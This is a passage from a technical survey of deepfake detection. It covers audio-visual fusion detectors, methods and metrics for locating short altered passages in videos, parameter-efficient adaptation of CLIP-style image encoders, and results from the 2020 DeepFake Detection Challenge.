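The ranking of the detectors is much less certain, because the test had only 40 videos and each one changes a detector's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. LipForensics, which uses only the picture, got 37 right, and the three best detectors each got 39. The 95% confidence intervals for these scores overlap, at about 80% to 98% and about 87% to nearly 100%, so the test is too small to show that fusion beats a picture-only detector. One fusion detector, AV-Lip-Sync, did worse than LipForensics.

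LipForensics also flagged 19 of the 20 fakes, so it caught at least three of the four with a genuine picture. This is odd because the detector receives no sound and got only 49% right on the larger set of voice-only fakes. The researchers chose the 40 videos by hand, and four clips are too few to tell whether LipForensics detected something in the picture or was right by chance.

### Fusion detectors since 2025

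Newer detectors tend to keep separate evidence from the audio and video streams alongside the fused features. *Next-Frame Feature Prediction for Multimodal Deepfake Detection and Temporal Localization* (2025) criticises an earlier detector, MRDF, for discarding its single-stream classifiers after training and relying only on the fused features. The paper's detector combines both kinds of evidence through cross-attention and gains nearly 4 points of AUC over a version of MRDF on FakeAVCeleb. It reaches 94.8% accuracy and an AUC of 96.3, which are 11.1 and 7.1 points above the published AVoiD-DF figures but still behind AVFF.

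Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Leave No Stone Unturned*, extend AVFF's approach in a detector called HAVIC. It too learns from real videos first, by rebuilding hidden parts of each stream and by predicting an overall summary of one stream from the other. A third task matches sound and picture segment by segment. Neighbouring segments of one video resemble each other, so the loss penalises confusing them less. For segments t and t′ of the same video, the weight is

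**w = 1 − 2σ(−|t − t′|)**

where σ is the sigmoid function. Adjacent segments get a weight of 0.46 and segments three steps apart get 0.91. Cross-attention in both directions then combines the streams, and the detector gives separate verdicts on the picture, the sound and the whole video. On the hardest of its cross-dataset tests, HAVIC raised AUC by 9.37 points and average precision by 9.39 over earlier detectors. Its developers also released a test set of clips from commercial generators such as Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, which create picture and sound from a text prompt or a still image.

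Such generators also produce scenes without a speaking face, and the case for fusion is weaker for those scenes. In *Less is More* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most of the same team measured how similar a video's sound and picture features are and treated low similarity as a sign of forgery. The AUC was 82.48 on FakeAVCeleb but 40.28 on MVAD, a collection of general scenes. The fakes in MVAD matched their soundtracks better than the real videos did. Real footage often has music or unrelated noise over it. The team's detector for such material, DAV-Det, returns to two independent networks and takes the higher of their scores. It won a 2026 challenge on detecting AI-generated video with sound.

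## Finding a short altered passage in a longer video

The detectors described so far give one answer for a whole video, but a forger may need to change only one word. *Do You Really Mean That?* (Cai, Stefanov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a fake that changes "Vaccinations are safe" to "Vaccinations are dangerous", reversing the speaker's meaning while leaving nearly every frame genuine.

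Temporal localisation means finding when each altered passage starts and ends. *Next-Frame Feature Prediction for Multimodal Deepfake Detection and Temporal Localization* describes it as a special case, where forgery is the only kind of event, of action detection, which finds events in long videos. Most localisation detectors borrow their design from action detection.

### Why averaging over the whole video fails

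Averaging frame scores can hide a manipulation that fills an eighth of a video, and a changed word often takes up much less. At 25 frames per second, a ten-second clip has 250 frames. If a forger alters eight in a row, about a third of a second, the usual sample of 32 evenly spaced frames would probably include only one of them, and the detector would average its score with 31 low ones.

Chugh and colleagues described this dilution in 2020. They joined pieces of real and fake videos of the same person and gave each one-second segment its own dissonance score. The scores showed roughly where the fake pieces were, but fixed-length segments cannot mark exact boundaries.

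Another remedy is to use the highest frame score as the video's score. *AV-Deepfake1M* (Cai, Hayat and colleagues, 2023) compared this rule with averaging the frame scores, using a large collection of videos with altered words. The highest score beat the average for all five detectors tested, and raised Xception's AUC from 61.44 to 68.68. But with this rule, a single wrongly flagged frame can make a real video look fake.

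Whole-video labels cause a similar problem in training. If a clip is labeled only "fake", a frame-level detector is trained to classify all 250 frames as fake, though 242 are real. Meso4, a small CNN, had an AUC of 50.22 on this collection when trained with whole-video labels and 63.05 when trained with a label for each frame.

### Scoring by overlap

A localisation detector returns a list of passages, each with a start time, an end time and a confidence. To judge a prediction, researchers divide the time it shares with the true passage by the total time the two cover. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU:

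**IoU = shared time / total time covered**

Suppose a fake passage runs from 4.0 to 4.8 seconds and the detector predicts 4.1 to 5.0. The two intervals overlap for 0.7 seconds and together cover 1.0 second, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.7. The prediction counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

Average precision (AP) combines many such judgements. The researchers rank all predictions by confidence. At each correct prediction, they calculate the share of predictions so far that are correct. They add up these shares and divide by the number of true passages. Suppose a test contains two fake passages and the detector makes three predictions:

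| Confidence | IoU with a true passage | Correct at 0.5 | Correct at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| 0.8 | 0 | No | No |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.5, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so AP@0.5 is (1 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.83. At 0.75, the only correct prediction comes third, with a share of 1/3, and the missed passage adds nothing, so AP@0.75 is 0.33 / 2 = 0.17. Papers usually report these scores as 83 and 17. Many also report average recall (AR), the share of true passages that a detector finds with a limited number of predictions, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

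Dragar, Rot and colleagues (2024) point out in *W-TDL* that this scoring is strict for short passages. Fake passages in AV-Deepfake1M last 0.326 seconds on average, or about eight frames. If a prediction starts and ends one frame late on an eight-frame passage, the two share seven of the nine frames they cover together, an IoU of 0.78. The same error on a two-second passage gives an IoU of 49/51, or 0.96.

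### LAV-DF: replacing words with their opposites

The dataset that Cai and Stefanov's team released in 2022, Localized Audio Visual DeepFake (LAV-DF), contains 136,304 clips of 153 people. Of these, 99,873 include at least one fake passage. The team took English-language clips from VoxCeleb2, transcribed them and had a program replace words with antonyms. The program chose the replacement that changed the emotional tone of the transcript most:

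**choice = argmax |S(D) − S(D′)|**

The program chooses the word whose replacement changes the transcript's sentiment score the most. For example, if replacing "safe" moves the score from 0.4 to −0.5 and replacing another word moves it to 0.3, the program replaces "safe". It makes at most one replacement in clips shorter than ten seconds and at most two in longer clips.

SV2TTS generated the new word in an imitation of the speaker's voice, and Wav2Lip redrew the mouth. The fakes alter the sound, the picture or both. The fake passages last 0.65 seconds on average.

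### BA-TFD: scoring every possible passage

The same team built Boundary Aware Temporal Forgery Detection (BA-TFD), a detector for this data. A 3D CNN turns the video into one feature vector per frame. A second CNN processes the spectrogram and shortens it in time to produce one audio vector per video frame. Training compares the two vectors with a contrastive loss like the one Chugh's team used.

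Two small classifiers then classify every frame as real or fake, one using the video and the other using the audio. Each stream has its own labels, so genuine video frames count as real even when the word spoken over them is cloned.

To find boundaries, the detector fills in a table for each stream, called a boundary map. Each column stands for a starting frame and each row for a length. A clip of 250 frames with passages of up to 40 frames, or 1.6 seconds, has 250 × 40 = 10,000 possible passages. The training target M for each cell is the overlap between that candidate and the true passage, so the candidate from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds in the earlier example has a target of 0.7. The loss is the average squared error over the D lengths and T starting frames:

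**L_b = (1 / DT) Σ (M̂ − M)²**

The detector combines the picture map and the sound map with weights that it calculates for each cell:

**M̂ = (W_v M̂_v + W_a M̂_a) / (W_v + W_a)**

If only the voice is fake, a cell might score 0.1 in the picture map and 0.9 in the sound map. With a weight of 1 for picture and 3 for sound, the combined score is (0.1 + 2.7) / 4 = 0.7. Neighbouring cells describe almost the same passage, so a final step lowers the confidence of candidates that overlap a higher-scoring one.

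BA-TFD had an AP@0.5 of 76.90 on LAV-DF, but its AP@0.75 was 38.50 and its AP@0.95 only 0.25, so its predicted boundaries were approximate. Training with only the boundary losses gave an AP@0.5 of 54.70, and adding the frame classifiers raised it to 76.50. The contrastive loss, which uses the match between voice and face, added only 0.4 points.

Cai and colleagues also used the highest confidence given to any passage as the score for the whole video, which gave an AUC of 99.0. The frequency-based F3-Net scored 52.0, which they attribute to its assumption that a fake video is fake throughout. Scoring single frames can still work, since Efficient ViT, the CNN-transformer hybrid, reached 96.5 when trained with frame labels. *Glitch in the Matrix* (2023) introduced BA-TFD+, a successor to BA-TFD that uses transformers at several time scales and raised the AP@0.5 to 96.30 and the AP@0.75 to 84.96.

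### UMMAFormer: predicting boundaries from each moment

*UMMAFormer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) takes features from two pretrained networks. One learned to recognise human actions from pixels and from motion between frames, and the other learned from general sound recordings. UMMAFormer resamples their output to 768 time steps and processes it with a transformer.

An autoencoder first learns to rebuild the features of unaltered videos, so it should rebuild altered passages less well. Because some real passages are hard to rebuild and some fakes are easy, the method does more than flag large errors. An attention layer compares the original and rebuilt features, taking its queries and values from the original and its keys from the rebuilt ones. Its weights depend on how closely each moment of the original resembles each moment of the reconstruction, and the network learns which patterns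 indicate forgery.

The transformer then represents the clip at five time scales, each half as detailed as the one before. A very short passage can disappear at the coarse scales, so the model has an extra branch at full detail, connected to the others by cross-attention.

At every time step, UMMAFormer predicts whether that moment is fake and how far away the passage's start and end are, instead of filling in a table of candidates. If at 4.4 seconds it predicts a start 0.3 seconds earlier and an end 0.6 seconds later, the passage runs from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds. This output stage comes from ActionFormer, an action detector.

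On LAV-DF, UMMAFormer reached an AP of 98.83 at a threshold of 0.5, 95.54 at 0.75 and 37.61 at 0.95. Most of the improvement over BA-TFD came from ActionFormer and the pretrained features, since ActionFormer alone scored 97.58, 93.75 and 40.38 with the same input. UMMAFormer's additions to ActionFormer lowered AP@0.95 on LAV-DF but raised it from 28.11 to 62.43 on TVIL, a dataset of videos with erased objects.

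A version that used only the picture had an AP@0.5 of 97.30, although about a third of the fakes have only altered sound. When a cloned word was longer or shorter than the original, the builders of the LAV-DF dataset stretched or shortened the genuine frames to fit. This could leave traces of editing even in a "real" picture, which may explain the score.

### AV-Deepfake1M: a language model chooses the words

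LAV-DF soon became too easy for localisation detectors, and the program that chose its antonyms used a few words very often. AV-Deepfake1M is much larger, with 286,721 real and 860,039 fake clips of 2,068 people, again from VoxCeleb2. The researchers gave ChatGPT each transcript with a few examples and asked it to reverse the meaning by replacing, deleting or inserting words. For each change, ChatGPT returned the operation, the old word, the new word and the position. There was one change for every ten seconds of a clip, rounded up, so a 25-second clip had three.

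The new speech came from VITS, a speech program trained separately for many of the speakers, and YourTTS, which can imitate a new speaker. Background noise was separated from the original recording and added back to the fake words. TalkLip generated the matching lip movements.

People found these fakes hard to detect. In one study, 25 participants with experience of video manipulation distinguished real videos from fake ones with 68.64% accuracy on AV-Deepfake1M and 84.03% on LAV-DF. They rarely located the altered passage correctly, with an AP@0.5 of 1.92 on AV-Deepfake1M and 14.17 on LAV-DF.

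Detectors also did much worse on the new dataset:

| Detector | LAV-DF: AP@0.5 | AP@0.75 | AP@0.95 | AV-Deepfake1M: AP@0.5 | AP@0.75 | AP@0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-TFD | 79.15 | 38.57 | 0.24 | 37.37 | 6.34 | 0.02 |
| BA-TFD+ | 96.30 | 84.96 | 4.44 | 44.42 | 13.64 | 0.03 |
| UMMAFormer | 98.83 | 95.54 | 37.61 | 51.64 | 28.07 | 1.58 |

Better voices and lips are only part of the explanation. The fake passages are half as long as those in LAV-DF, so the same timing error lowers the score more. Cai and colleagues also gave UMMAFormer different visual features from those in its original tests.

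BA-TFD+ and UMMAFormer struggle with different kinds of fakes. Without the clips in which only the sound was altered, BA-TFD+ had an AP@0.5 of 65.85 and UMMAFormer 39.07. Without the clips in which only the picture was altered, BA-TFD+ scored 33.23 and UMMAFormer 68.68. BA-TFD+ apparently relies more on the picture and UMMAFormer more on the sound.

### The 2024 and 2025 challenges

*1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge* (Cai, Dhall and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition that the dataset's creators organised in 2024. The competition had two tasks, classifying whole videos and locating the fake passages. The localisation score is the mean of the average AP (at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95) and the average AR (with 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 predictions). A total of 191 teams registered, and the classification task received 51% more submissions than localisation.

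A team from the company Gradiant won the localisation task by combining a sound model with a UMMAFormer-style network that processed pixels and motion. The organisers' account does not include the winning scores. Dragar's entry, W-TDL, scored 82.62 out of 100 and finished outside the top three, so the winners presumably scored higher. UMMAFormer scored 32.49.

W-TDL uses a speech model to classify sound in 20-millisecond steps and a vision transformer to classify single frames. Only 3.7% of the audio steps were fake, so the team trained on 1.28-second windows around the fake passages, which raised the share to 14.4%. Where both models found the same passage, the team lowered the vision model's confidence, because the speech model placed boundaries more precisely. This raised the validation score from 0.80 to 0.85. Shortcuts in the dataset, such as a brief silence at each end of a fake passage,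 may have helped the speech model.

*AV-Deepfake1M++* (Cai, Chuchra and colleagues, 2025) expanded the collection to 2,051,154 clips of 7,109 people for the 2025 challenge. It added real videos from two more sources, newer voice and lip-sync programs, and damage such as noise, blur and echo. The test clips have different people and generators from the training clips, and different kinds of damage, including dropped frames and stuttering sound.

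| Challenge | System | Score | AP@0.5 | AP@0.75 | AP@0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | UMMAFormer (baseline) | 32.49 | 51.64 | 28.07 | 1.58 |
| 2024 | W-TDL | 82.62 | 94.75 | 88.75 | 50.66 |
| 2025 | BA-TFD+ (baseline) | 14.71 | 14.01 | 2.35 | 0.00 |
| 2025 | Pindrop Labs (winner) | 67.20 | 77.94 | 66.52 | 34.27 |

The Pindrop entry, described in *Pindrop it!* (Klein, Tak and colleagues, 2025), finished more than 12 points ahead of the next team. BA-TFD+ did badly even after the organisers retrained it on the new data. Results were much better for classifying whole videos. A team from XJTU SunFlower Lab reached an AUC of 97.83, while Xception scored 55.09. The best systems usually detected that a clip contained a fake passage but missed many of the exact boundaries.

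### Words, smaller networks and longer videos

Localisation research in 2026 still uses LAV-DF and AV-Deepfake1M. *Word-Anchored Temporal Forgery Localization* (2026) classifies each spoken word as real or fake instead of estimating boundaries, and reports the best results so far on both datasets. This approach suits the data because the forgeries in both replace whole words at times taken from a transcript. It would be less suited to edits that cover part of a word or a stretch without speech. The paper acknowledges that finding traces that hold across datasets remains an open problem.

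*LoCC* (2026) uses only the mouth region and about 11 million parameters, compared with about 130 million for one earlier method. It is competitive on LAV-DF at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 but weaker at 0.95. *GEM-TFL* (2026) reduces the labelling work by training without the exact times of the fake passages.

*AV-FABLE* (2026), the newest dataset, uses long-form videos and isn't limited to faces. Its fakes include replaced or inserted objects, replaced sound effects and altered speech. One example video has two altered events in the picture and two in the sound, all at different times. The detector found both sound events and one picture event, with overlaps between 0.753 and 0.973, but missed the other picture event. In other examples, it missed an inserted object and raised a false alarm on an unaltered video.

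## Adapting large pretrained image encoders

Most of the detectors described so far use filters, losses or input layouts that researchers designed to bring out a particular trace of forgery. From 2023, many researchers instead took a vision transformer that another laboratory had trained on a very large collection of ordinary images and changed as little of it as they could, so the main design question became which weights to change.

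Detectors usually start from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions from the web. Its contrastive loss matches images with captions, as AVFF's matches sound with picture. Most detectors use the ViT-L/14 version, which has 24 layers, about 300 million parameters and patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Meta's DINO learns without captions, by training one copy of the network to match another copy's output for a different view of the same image. Meta's Perception Encoder is a newer CLIP-style model.

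### A linear classifier on frozen features

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, wanted a detector for any kind of generated image, whether a face or an outdoor scene. They kept CLIP frozen and used it to turn every training image into a vector of 768 numbers. One version of their detector finds the closest real and the closest fake training image, by cosine distance, and gives a new image the label of the closer one. The other version trains a single linear layer:

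**p(fake) = sigmoid(w · φ(x) + b)**

Here φ(x) is the frozen encoder's vector for image x, and training changes only w and b. Together they contain 769 numbers, so the classifier has little capacity to memorise the training fakes.

This approach is weak on manipulated faces. After training on FaceForensics++, a linear classifier on frozen CLIP had a video-level AUC of 77.7 on Celeb-DF in *Forensics Adapter* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2024) and 74.6 in tests by Yermakov and colleagues, compared with 73.7 for Xception in the LipForensics comparison. The team that trained on drifting facial features reported 90.0 for a CLIP encoder alone, so the scores of such baselines depend heavily on how researchers train them and what input they use.

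Cui et al. suggest that CLIP's information about forgery is mixed with a lot of unrelated information. The classifier also receives a vector that summarises the whole image. A face swap alters a small area and leaves a face that still matches the caption "a man speaking", so this vector may hardly change.

### Why full fine-tuning overfits

Frozen features are not enough, but fine-tuning every weight can work even worse. Yermakov and colleagues fine-tuned all of CLIP on FaceForensics++, as Rössler's team had done with XceptionNet, and got a mean AUC of 57.9 over 13 unseen datasets, compared with 76.1 for the frozen encoder.

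Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, trace such failures to an imbalance in the training data. The fakes in FaceForensics++ come from four programs and resemble one another, while the real faces vary widely. A network can therefore lower its loss quickly by learning the marks of those four programs and classifying everything else as real. Early in Xception's training, the loss on real images was about 100 times the loss on fakes, because the network had already fitted the fakes. In plots of its features, fakes from the four programs formed one cluster, and real faces and fakes from other programs formed the other.

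The team also measured how varied the features were, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Two directions accounted for nearly all the variation in Xception's features, so the detector cannot detect an unfamiliar fake that differs from real faces only in some third direction. CLIP's features are much more varied at first, but fine-tuning all its weights reduced their variation to similarly few directions.

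The severity of the collapse also depends on training settings. Yermakov's team used a learning rate that rose to 3 × 10⁻⁴, and its ablation runs differed only in the component under test. In *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Image Detection with Vision Transformers*, Srinanda, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three large encoders at 10⁻⁶, a rate 300 times lower, on about 262,000 images from eight collections. On a competition's test images, the encoders reached AUCs of 92.8, 94.1 and 94.1. Averaging their scores raised the AUC to 96.8 and won the competition. The detector that Yan, Wang and colleagues built to prevent overfitting scored 89.7. However, the test images came from the same eight collections as the training images, so this was easier than detecting fakes from an unseen dataset.

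### Forensics Adapter: a small network beside CLIP

Cui and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained a second network next to it. This adapter consists of the first eight layers of a very small vision transformer and has 5.7 million parameters. Its task is to find the border where forged content meets the original face. The researchers blur the mask of altered pixels, M, so that its values slide from 1 to 0 across the edge, and calculate the training target as

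**B = 4M(1 − M)**

B is 0 deep inside the forged area, where M is 1, and outside it, where M is 0. On the edge, M is 0.5 and B is 1. Most of the image lies far from any border, so the loss sets the prediction to zero in patches that contain no border.

Two contrastive losses support this task. One separates the features of forged patches from those of genuine patches in the same face, and the other separates fake faces from real ones.

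The adapter receives CLIP's features from layers 1, 8 and 16, and passes its findings back by changing where CLIP directs its attention. The researchers make 128 extra copies of CLIP's class token. For these copies, the attention calculation becomes

**softmax(QKᵀ + Δ) V**

where Δ is a table of numbers from the adapter, one for each copy and patch. Suppose a copy would give equal weight to two patches, one on a seam and one on plain skin. If the adapter adds 2 to the seam's score, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. CLIP's own weights stay the same, and the copies now collect what CLIP encodes about the seam. A classifier on the copies gives the verdict.

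Video-level AUC rose from 77.7 for frozen CLIP to 95.7 on Celeb-DF, and from 74.2 to 87.2 on DFDC. In the frame-level ablation on Celeb-DF, the full method scored 90.0. The score fell to 86.0 without the border loss, 82.2 without the patch-level contrastive loss, and 89.9 without the loss that separates whole faces. Locating the forgery within the face therefore helped much more than comparing faces with one another. But this training requires a mask for every fake, and the method assumes the forger blended something into a real face. Cui's team excludes fully synthetic faces.

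An extended version also uses CLIP's text encoder during training. Captions that only labeled a face real or fake hardly improved detection. Captions that listed the altered parts, such as "the eyes, nose, and mouth", improved it on most datasets, though the video-level score on Celeb-DF fell from 95.7 to 94.0.

### Effort: training the least important directions

Yan, Wang and colleagues change CLIP's weights directly, but only the part that matters least to what CLIP already does. Their method, Effort, uses singular value decomposition, which rewrites a weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

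**W = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ**

Each term maps one input direction, v_i, to one output direction, u_i, with a strength given by the singular value σ_i. For each matrix in CLIP's self-attention layers, Effort sorts the terms by strength, freezes the strongest r and trains the rest. If a matrix had singular values of 10, 4 and 0.5 and r were 2, the trainable term's squared strength would be 0.25 out of a total of 116.25, or about 0.2%.

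Two penalties stop the trained part from disturbing the frozen part:

**L_orth = ‖ÛᵀÛ − I‖² + ‖V̂ᵀV̂ − I‖²**

**L_size = | ‖Ŵ‖² − ‖W‖² |**

Û and V̂ contain all the output and input directions, both frozen and trained, and I is the identity matrix. The first penalty is zero when all directions are at right angles to one another, so new forgery features cannot overwrite CLIP's main ones. The second keeps the overall strength of the new matrix, Ŵ, equal to that of the original.

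The team reasons that every fake starts from something real, so a detector that still represents what an image shows can compare a fake dog with real dogs, which is simpler than separating all fakes from all real images. It is less clear that the right-angle constraint is necessary. LoRA, a common method that adds a small unconstrained matrix to each weight matrix, did well in Yermakov's experiments, although Yan, Wang and colleagues argue that it can distort CLIP's features.

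### DFD-FCG: facial parts and several frames

Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More General Video-based Deepfake Detection through Facial Component Guided Adaptation*, extended side networks to video. They noticed that a fully fine-tuned CLIP tends to attend to generic areas of the image, and designed their detector, DFD-FCG, to attend to parts of the face. A small decoder takes the features from each of CLIP's 24 layers and, at each layer, uses four learned queries, one each for the lips, skin, eyes and nose, to collect information from the patches by cross-attention.

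To tie each query to its part, the team first averaged CLIP's features for that part over many faces. They shifted, resized and flipped the faces at random so that the average would describe an eye and not a position in the image. A guidance loss then pulls each query towards its own part and away from the other three:

**L_FCG = −(1/NL) Σ ln [ exp(τ cos(q_i, φ_i)) / Σ_j exp(τ cos(q_i, φ_j)) ]**

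Here q_i is the query for part i, φ_i is the average feature of that part, N is the number of parts, L is the number of layers and τ is a constant. (Han's team prints the formula without the minus sign, which would push each query away from its part.)

To detect change over time, the decoder takes 10 frames from a clip of two to four seconds. It compares each patch with the patch at the same position in the other frames, producing a 10 × 10 table of similarities for each position. Small filters then look for irregular patterns in these tables. The sampled frames are 0.2 to 0.4 seconds apart, too far to show flicker between neighbouring frames of the video. After training on FaceForensics++, DFD-FCG scored 95.0 on Celeb-DF and 81.8 on DFDC, but these scores do not show how much the time comparison and the facial parts each contributed.

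### GenD: rescaling the features CLIP already has

Yermakov and colleagues went furthest in simplifying the adaptation. Their detector, GenD, trains only the layer normalisation parameters and a linear classifier. Layer normalisation is a step that keeps the numbers inside a transformer in a stable range. For each token, it subtracts the mean μ of the token's features, divides by their standard deviation s, and then rescales and shifts each feature:

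**y_i = γ_i (x_i − μ) / s + β_i**

GenD trains only γ and β, which make up about 0.03% of the encoder, or roughly 100,000 parameters. If a feature responds weakly to a blending seam, training can raise its γ from 1 to 3 so that later layers receive a stronger signal. The large matrices that produce the features stay unchanged, so most of what CLIP learned is kept.

Before classification, GenD scales the class token to a length of 1, which places every face on the surface of a sphere. The loss has three parts:

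**L = L_cross-entropy + 0.1 L_align + 0.5 L_uniform**

**L_align = E ‖z_x − z_y‖², over pairs of the same class**

**L_uniform = log E exp(−2‖z_x − z_y‖²), over all pairs**

E stands for the average, and z_x and z_y are the scaled tokens of two faces. The alignment loss draws faces of the same class together, and the uniformity loss spreads all faces over the sphere. For two fakes at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.4, which gives an alignment loss of 0.4 and a uniformity loss of −0.8. If both fakes were at the same point, both losses would be 0, and the weighted total would be higher. The uniformity loss therefore counteracts the narrowing of features that accompanies overfitting.

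Yermakov's team trained each version five times on FaceForensics++ and averaged the results. The table gives the mean video-level AUC over 14 other datasets, released between 2019 and 2025.

| Encoder | Linear classifier only | With normalisation tuning | With the full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.0 | 90.3 | 91.2 |
| Perception Encoder | 70.7 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| DINOv3 | 74.9 | 91.3 | 91.6 |

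Nearly all the improvement came from normalisation tuning, which added 14.3 points for CLIP, while scaling the token and adding the two losses contributed 0.9. The gain from tuning varied widely between datasets, with 26.3 points on IDForge, a 2024 collection, and 2.6 on the Korean dataset KoDF. The three encoders ended within half a point of each other, although DINOv3 was trained without captions.

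The choice of which small set of weights to tune matters little. In a separate comparison over 13 datasets, the mean was 90.8 for tuning only the normalisation layers, 90.9 for tuning only the bias terms and 91.9 for LoRA. With the other parts of GenD added, normalisation tuning led with 92.1, against 91.7 for bias tuning and 91.4 for LoRA. These gaps are too small to rank the methods, because GenD's scores on individual datasets often varied by about a point between training runs. All three methods scored far above full fine-tuning, which reached 57.9.

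### Separating pretraining from architecture

The comparison of ViT-B/16 with two CNNs by Hasan's team left open whether a transformer's score comes from its design or from its pretraining. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Face Security Vision Foundation Model for Deepfake, Diffusion, and Spoofing Detection*, supply the missing experiment. They fine-tuned all the weights of the same transformer from different starting points, with identical settings, on FaceForensics++. These are the mean video-level AUCs on five other datasets, for three sizes of the network:

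| Starting weights | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.9 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 70.6 | 80.3 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet, filling in hidden patches | – | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| DINO | 74.9 | 79.3 | – |
| CLIP | – | 80.6 | 79.7 |
| 20 million faces with captions (FaRL) | – | 79.7 | – |
| 3 million real faces (FS-VFM) | 86.2 | 89.6 | 91.8 |

The architecture alone gives little. Starting from random weights, the transformer scored about 66 at every size. Xception, which has about as many parameters as the small transformer and also started from ImageNet, scored 74.9 to the transformer's 70.6. Pretraining on general images was worth about 15 points for the large transformer, and it hardly mattered whether that pretraining used labels, captions or neither. (The large CLIP model has 14-pixel patches and the others 16-pixel ones, so that one comparison is not exact.)

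FS-VFM, the team's own encoder, added another 10 points. Its pretraining hides one whole part of a real face, such as the nose, along with a share of every other part, and the network fills in the missing pixels. A second task trains the network to give the partly hidden face the same representation as the complete one. These two tasks explain only part of the gain. With about 100,000 real faces, they raised the mean over four datasets from 79.5, for the ordinary hidden-patch method, to 82.3. Longer training raised it to 83.9, and using 3 million faces raised it to 89.9. Training on faces does not explain the gain by itself, since FaRL was pretrained on nearly seven times as many and did no better than ImageNet pretraining.

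Every network in the table was fully fine-tuned, so the table also measures how well each set of weights withstands that process. The fully fine-tuned CLIP scored 83.3 on Celeb-DF, while GenD's lightly tuned CLIP scored 94.6, close to FS-VFM's 95.2. FS-VFM led GenD more clearly on Celeb-DF++, 91.1 to 85.9. Unlike CLIP, FS-VFM did worse with less tuning, and its mean fell from 91.8 to 86.4 when Wang, Lin and colleagues froze the large version and trained only a small module on top. Fine-tuning apparently does less harm to an encoder that has already learned how real faces look. Part of face pretraining's advantage over CLIP may therefore be protection from this harm, which light tuning also gives CLIP.

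### One attention layer across frames

GenD averages its frame scores, so it doesn't use changes over time. Yermakov's team tried adding a single self-attention layer to exchange information between the class tokens of different frames, but it brought no noticeable gain over averaging.

The result suggests that once a strong encoder has summarised each frame, the order and relation of those summaries add little. It is weak evidence about temporal cues in general, because a class token describes a whole face and may lose a slight wobble of the mouth before the new layer compares frames. If the layer received GenD's usual evenly spaced frames, its input also lacked the flicker between neighbouring frames. The team did not report tests with attention at individual patches, attention inside the encoder, closely spaced frames or pretraining on motion, all of which helped purpose-built temporal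 networks.

In *Spatiotemporal Message Flow Adapter for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since tested attention at individual patches inside the encoder. Their detector, STFlow, inserts six temporal attention layers between the first and last layers of a frozen CLIP encoder. Each patch exchanges information with patches at the same position in eight frames, taken ten frames apart. A separate spatial adapter, similar to those of Cui's and Han's teams, looks for forged areas within each frame.

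| Adapters in use | Celeb-DF v2 | DFDC | Mean of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.5 | 74.2 | 77.0 |
| Temporal only | 83.3 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| Spatial only | 91.2 | 78.1 | 86.5 |
| Both | 95.3 | 85.0 | 92.0 |

The temporal layers added 5.5 points to the spatial adapter's mean. Removing the three early temporal layers lowered the mean over three of the datasets by 5.0 points, and removing the three late ones lowered it by 3.2. This fits the idea that GenD's extra layer came too late, after the encoder had discarded most local detail.

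Some of the gain may not come from temporal cues, because the temporal layers also add trainable weights to a frozen encoder. GenD gained 14 points from changing a few weights without comparing any frames. Feeding STFlow eight copies of one frame would separate the two effects, but Shang and colleagues report no such test. STFlow's final lead over frame-level detectors is also small. Its best mean was 92.8, compared with 92.3 for DFD-HR, the best frame-level detector in the same comparison. Doubling STFlow's batch size, the number of clips per training step, changed its mean by 0.8 points, more than that lead.

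## Scores on datasets the detectors never saw

The newest CLIP-based detectors score within a point of each other, and leads that small are meaningful only if the tests are comparable. In 2020, a public competition scored more than 2,000 teams on the same hidden videos. Since then, most researchers have tested their own detectors on public datasets and copied rivals' scores from earlier papers.

### The 2020 competition

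Dolhansky and colleagues ran the DeepFake Detection Challenge with two test sets. During the competition, a leaderboard ranked entries on 4,000 public clips, which the organisers had filmed and faked in much the same way as the training data but with different actors. The final ranking used 10,000 hidden clips, half from the organisers' own footage, with 260 new actors, and half from the internet. The organisers distorted about 79% of their own hidden clips, sometimes with effects missing from the public set, such as a flower-crown filter.

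Entries were ranked by log loss, the average cross-entropy penalty over all videos, so lower is better. A program that gives every video a 0.5 probability of being fake scores 0.69.

| Team | Networks | All hidden clips | Organisers' clips | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | EfficientNet-B7 | 0.4279 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 |
| WM | Xception | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 |
| NTechLab | Several EfficientNets | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 |
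| Eighteen Years Old | Image and video CNNs | 0.4347 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 |
| The Medics | Seven networks, three of them 3D CNNs | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 |

On internet clips, the five best entries scored about the same as a constant guess of 0.5. This did not show up on the leaderboard because the public set contained no internet clips. Of the five, NTechLab had the best score on the organisers' clips and the worst on the internet clips, while the winner was fourth on the organisers' clips. Across all entries, though, teams that did well on one kind of clip tended to do well on the other.

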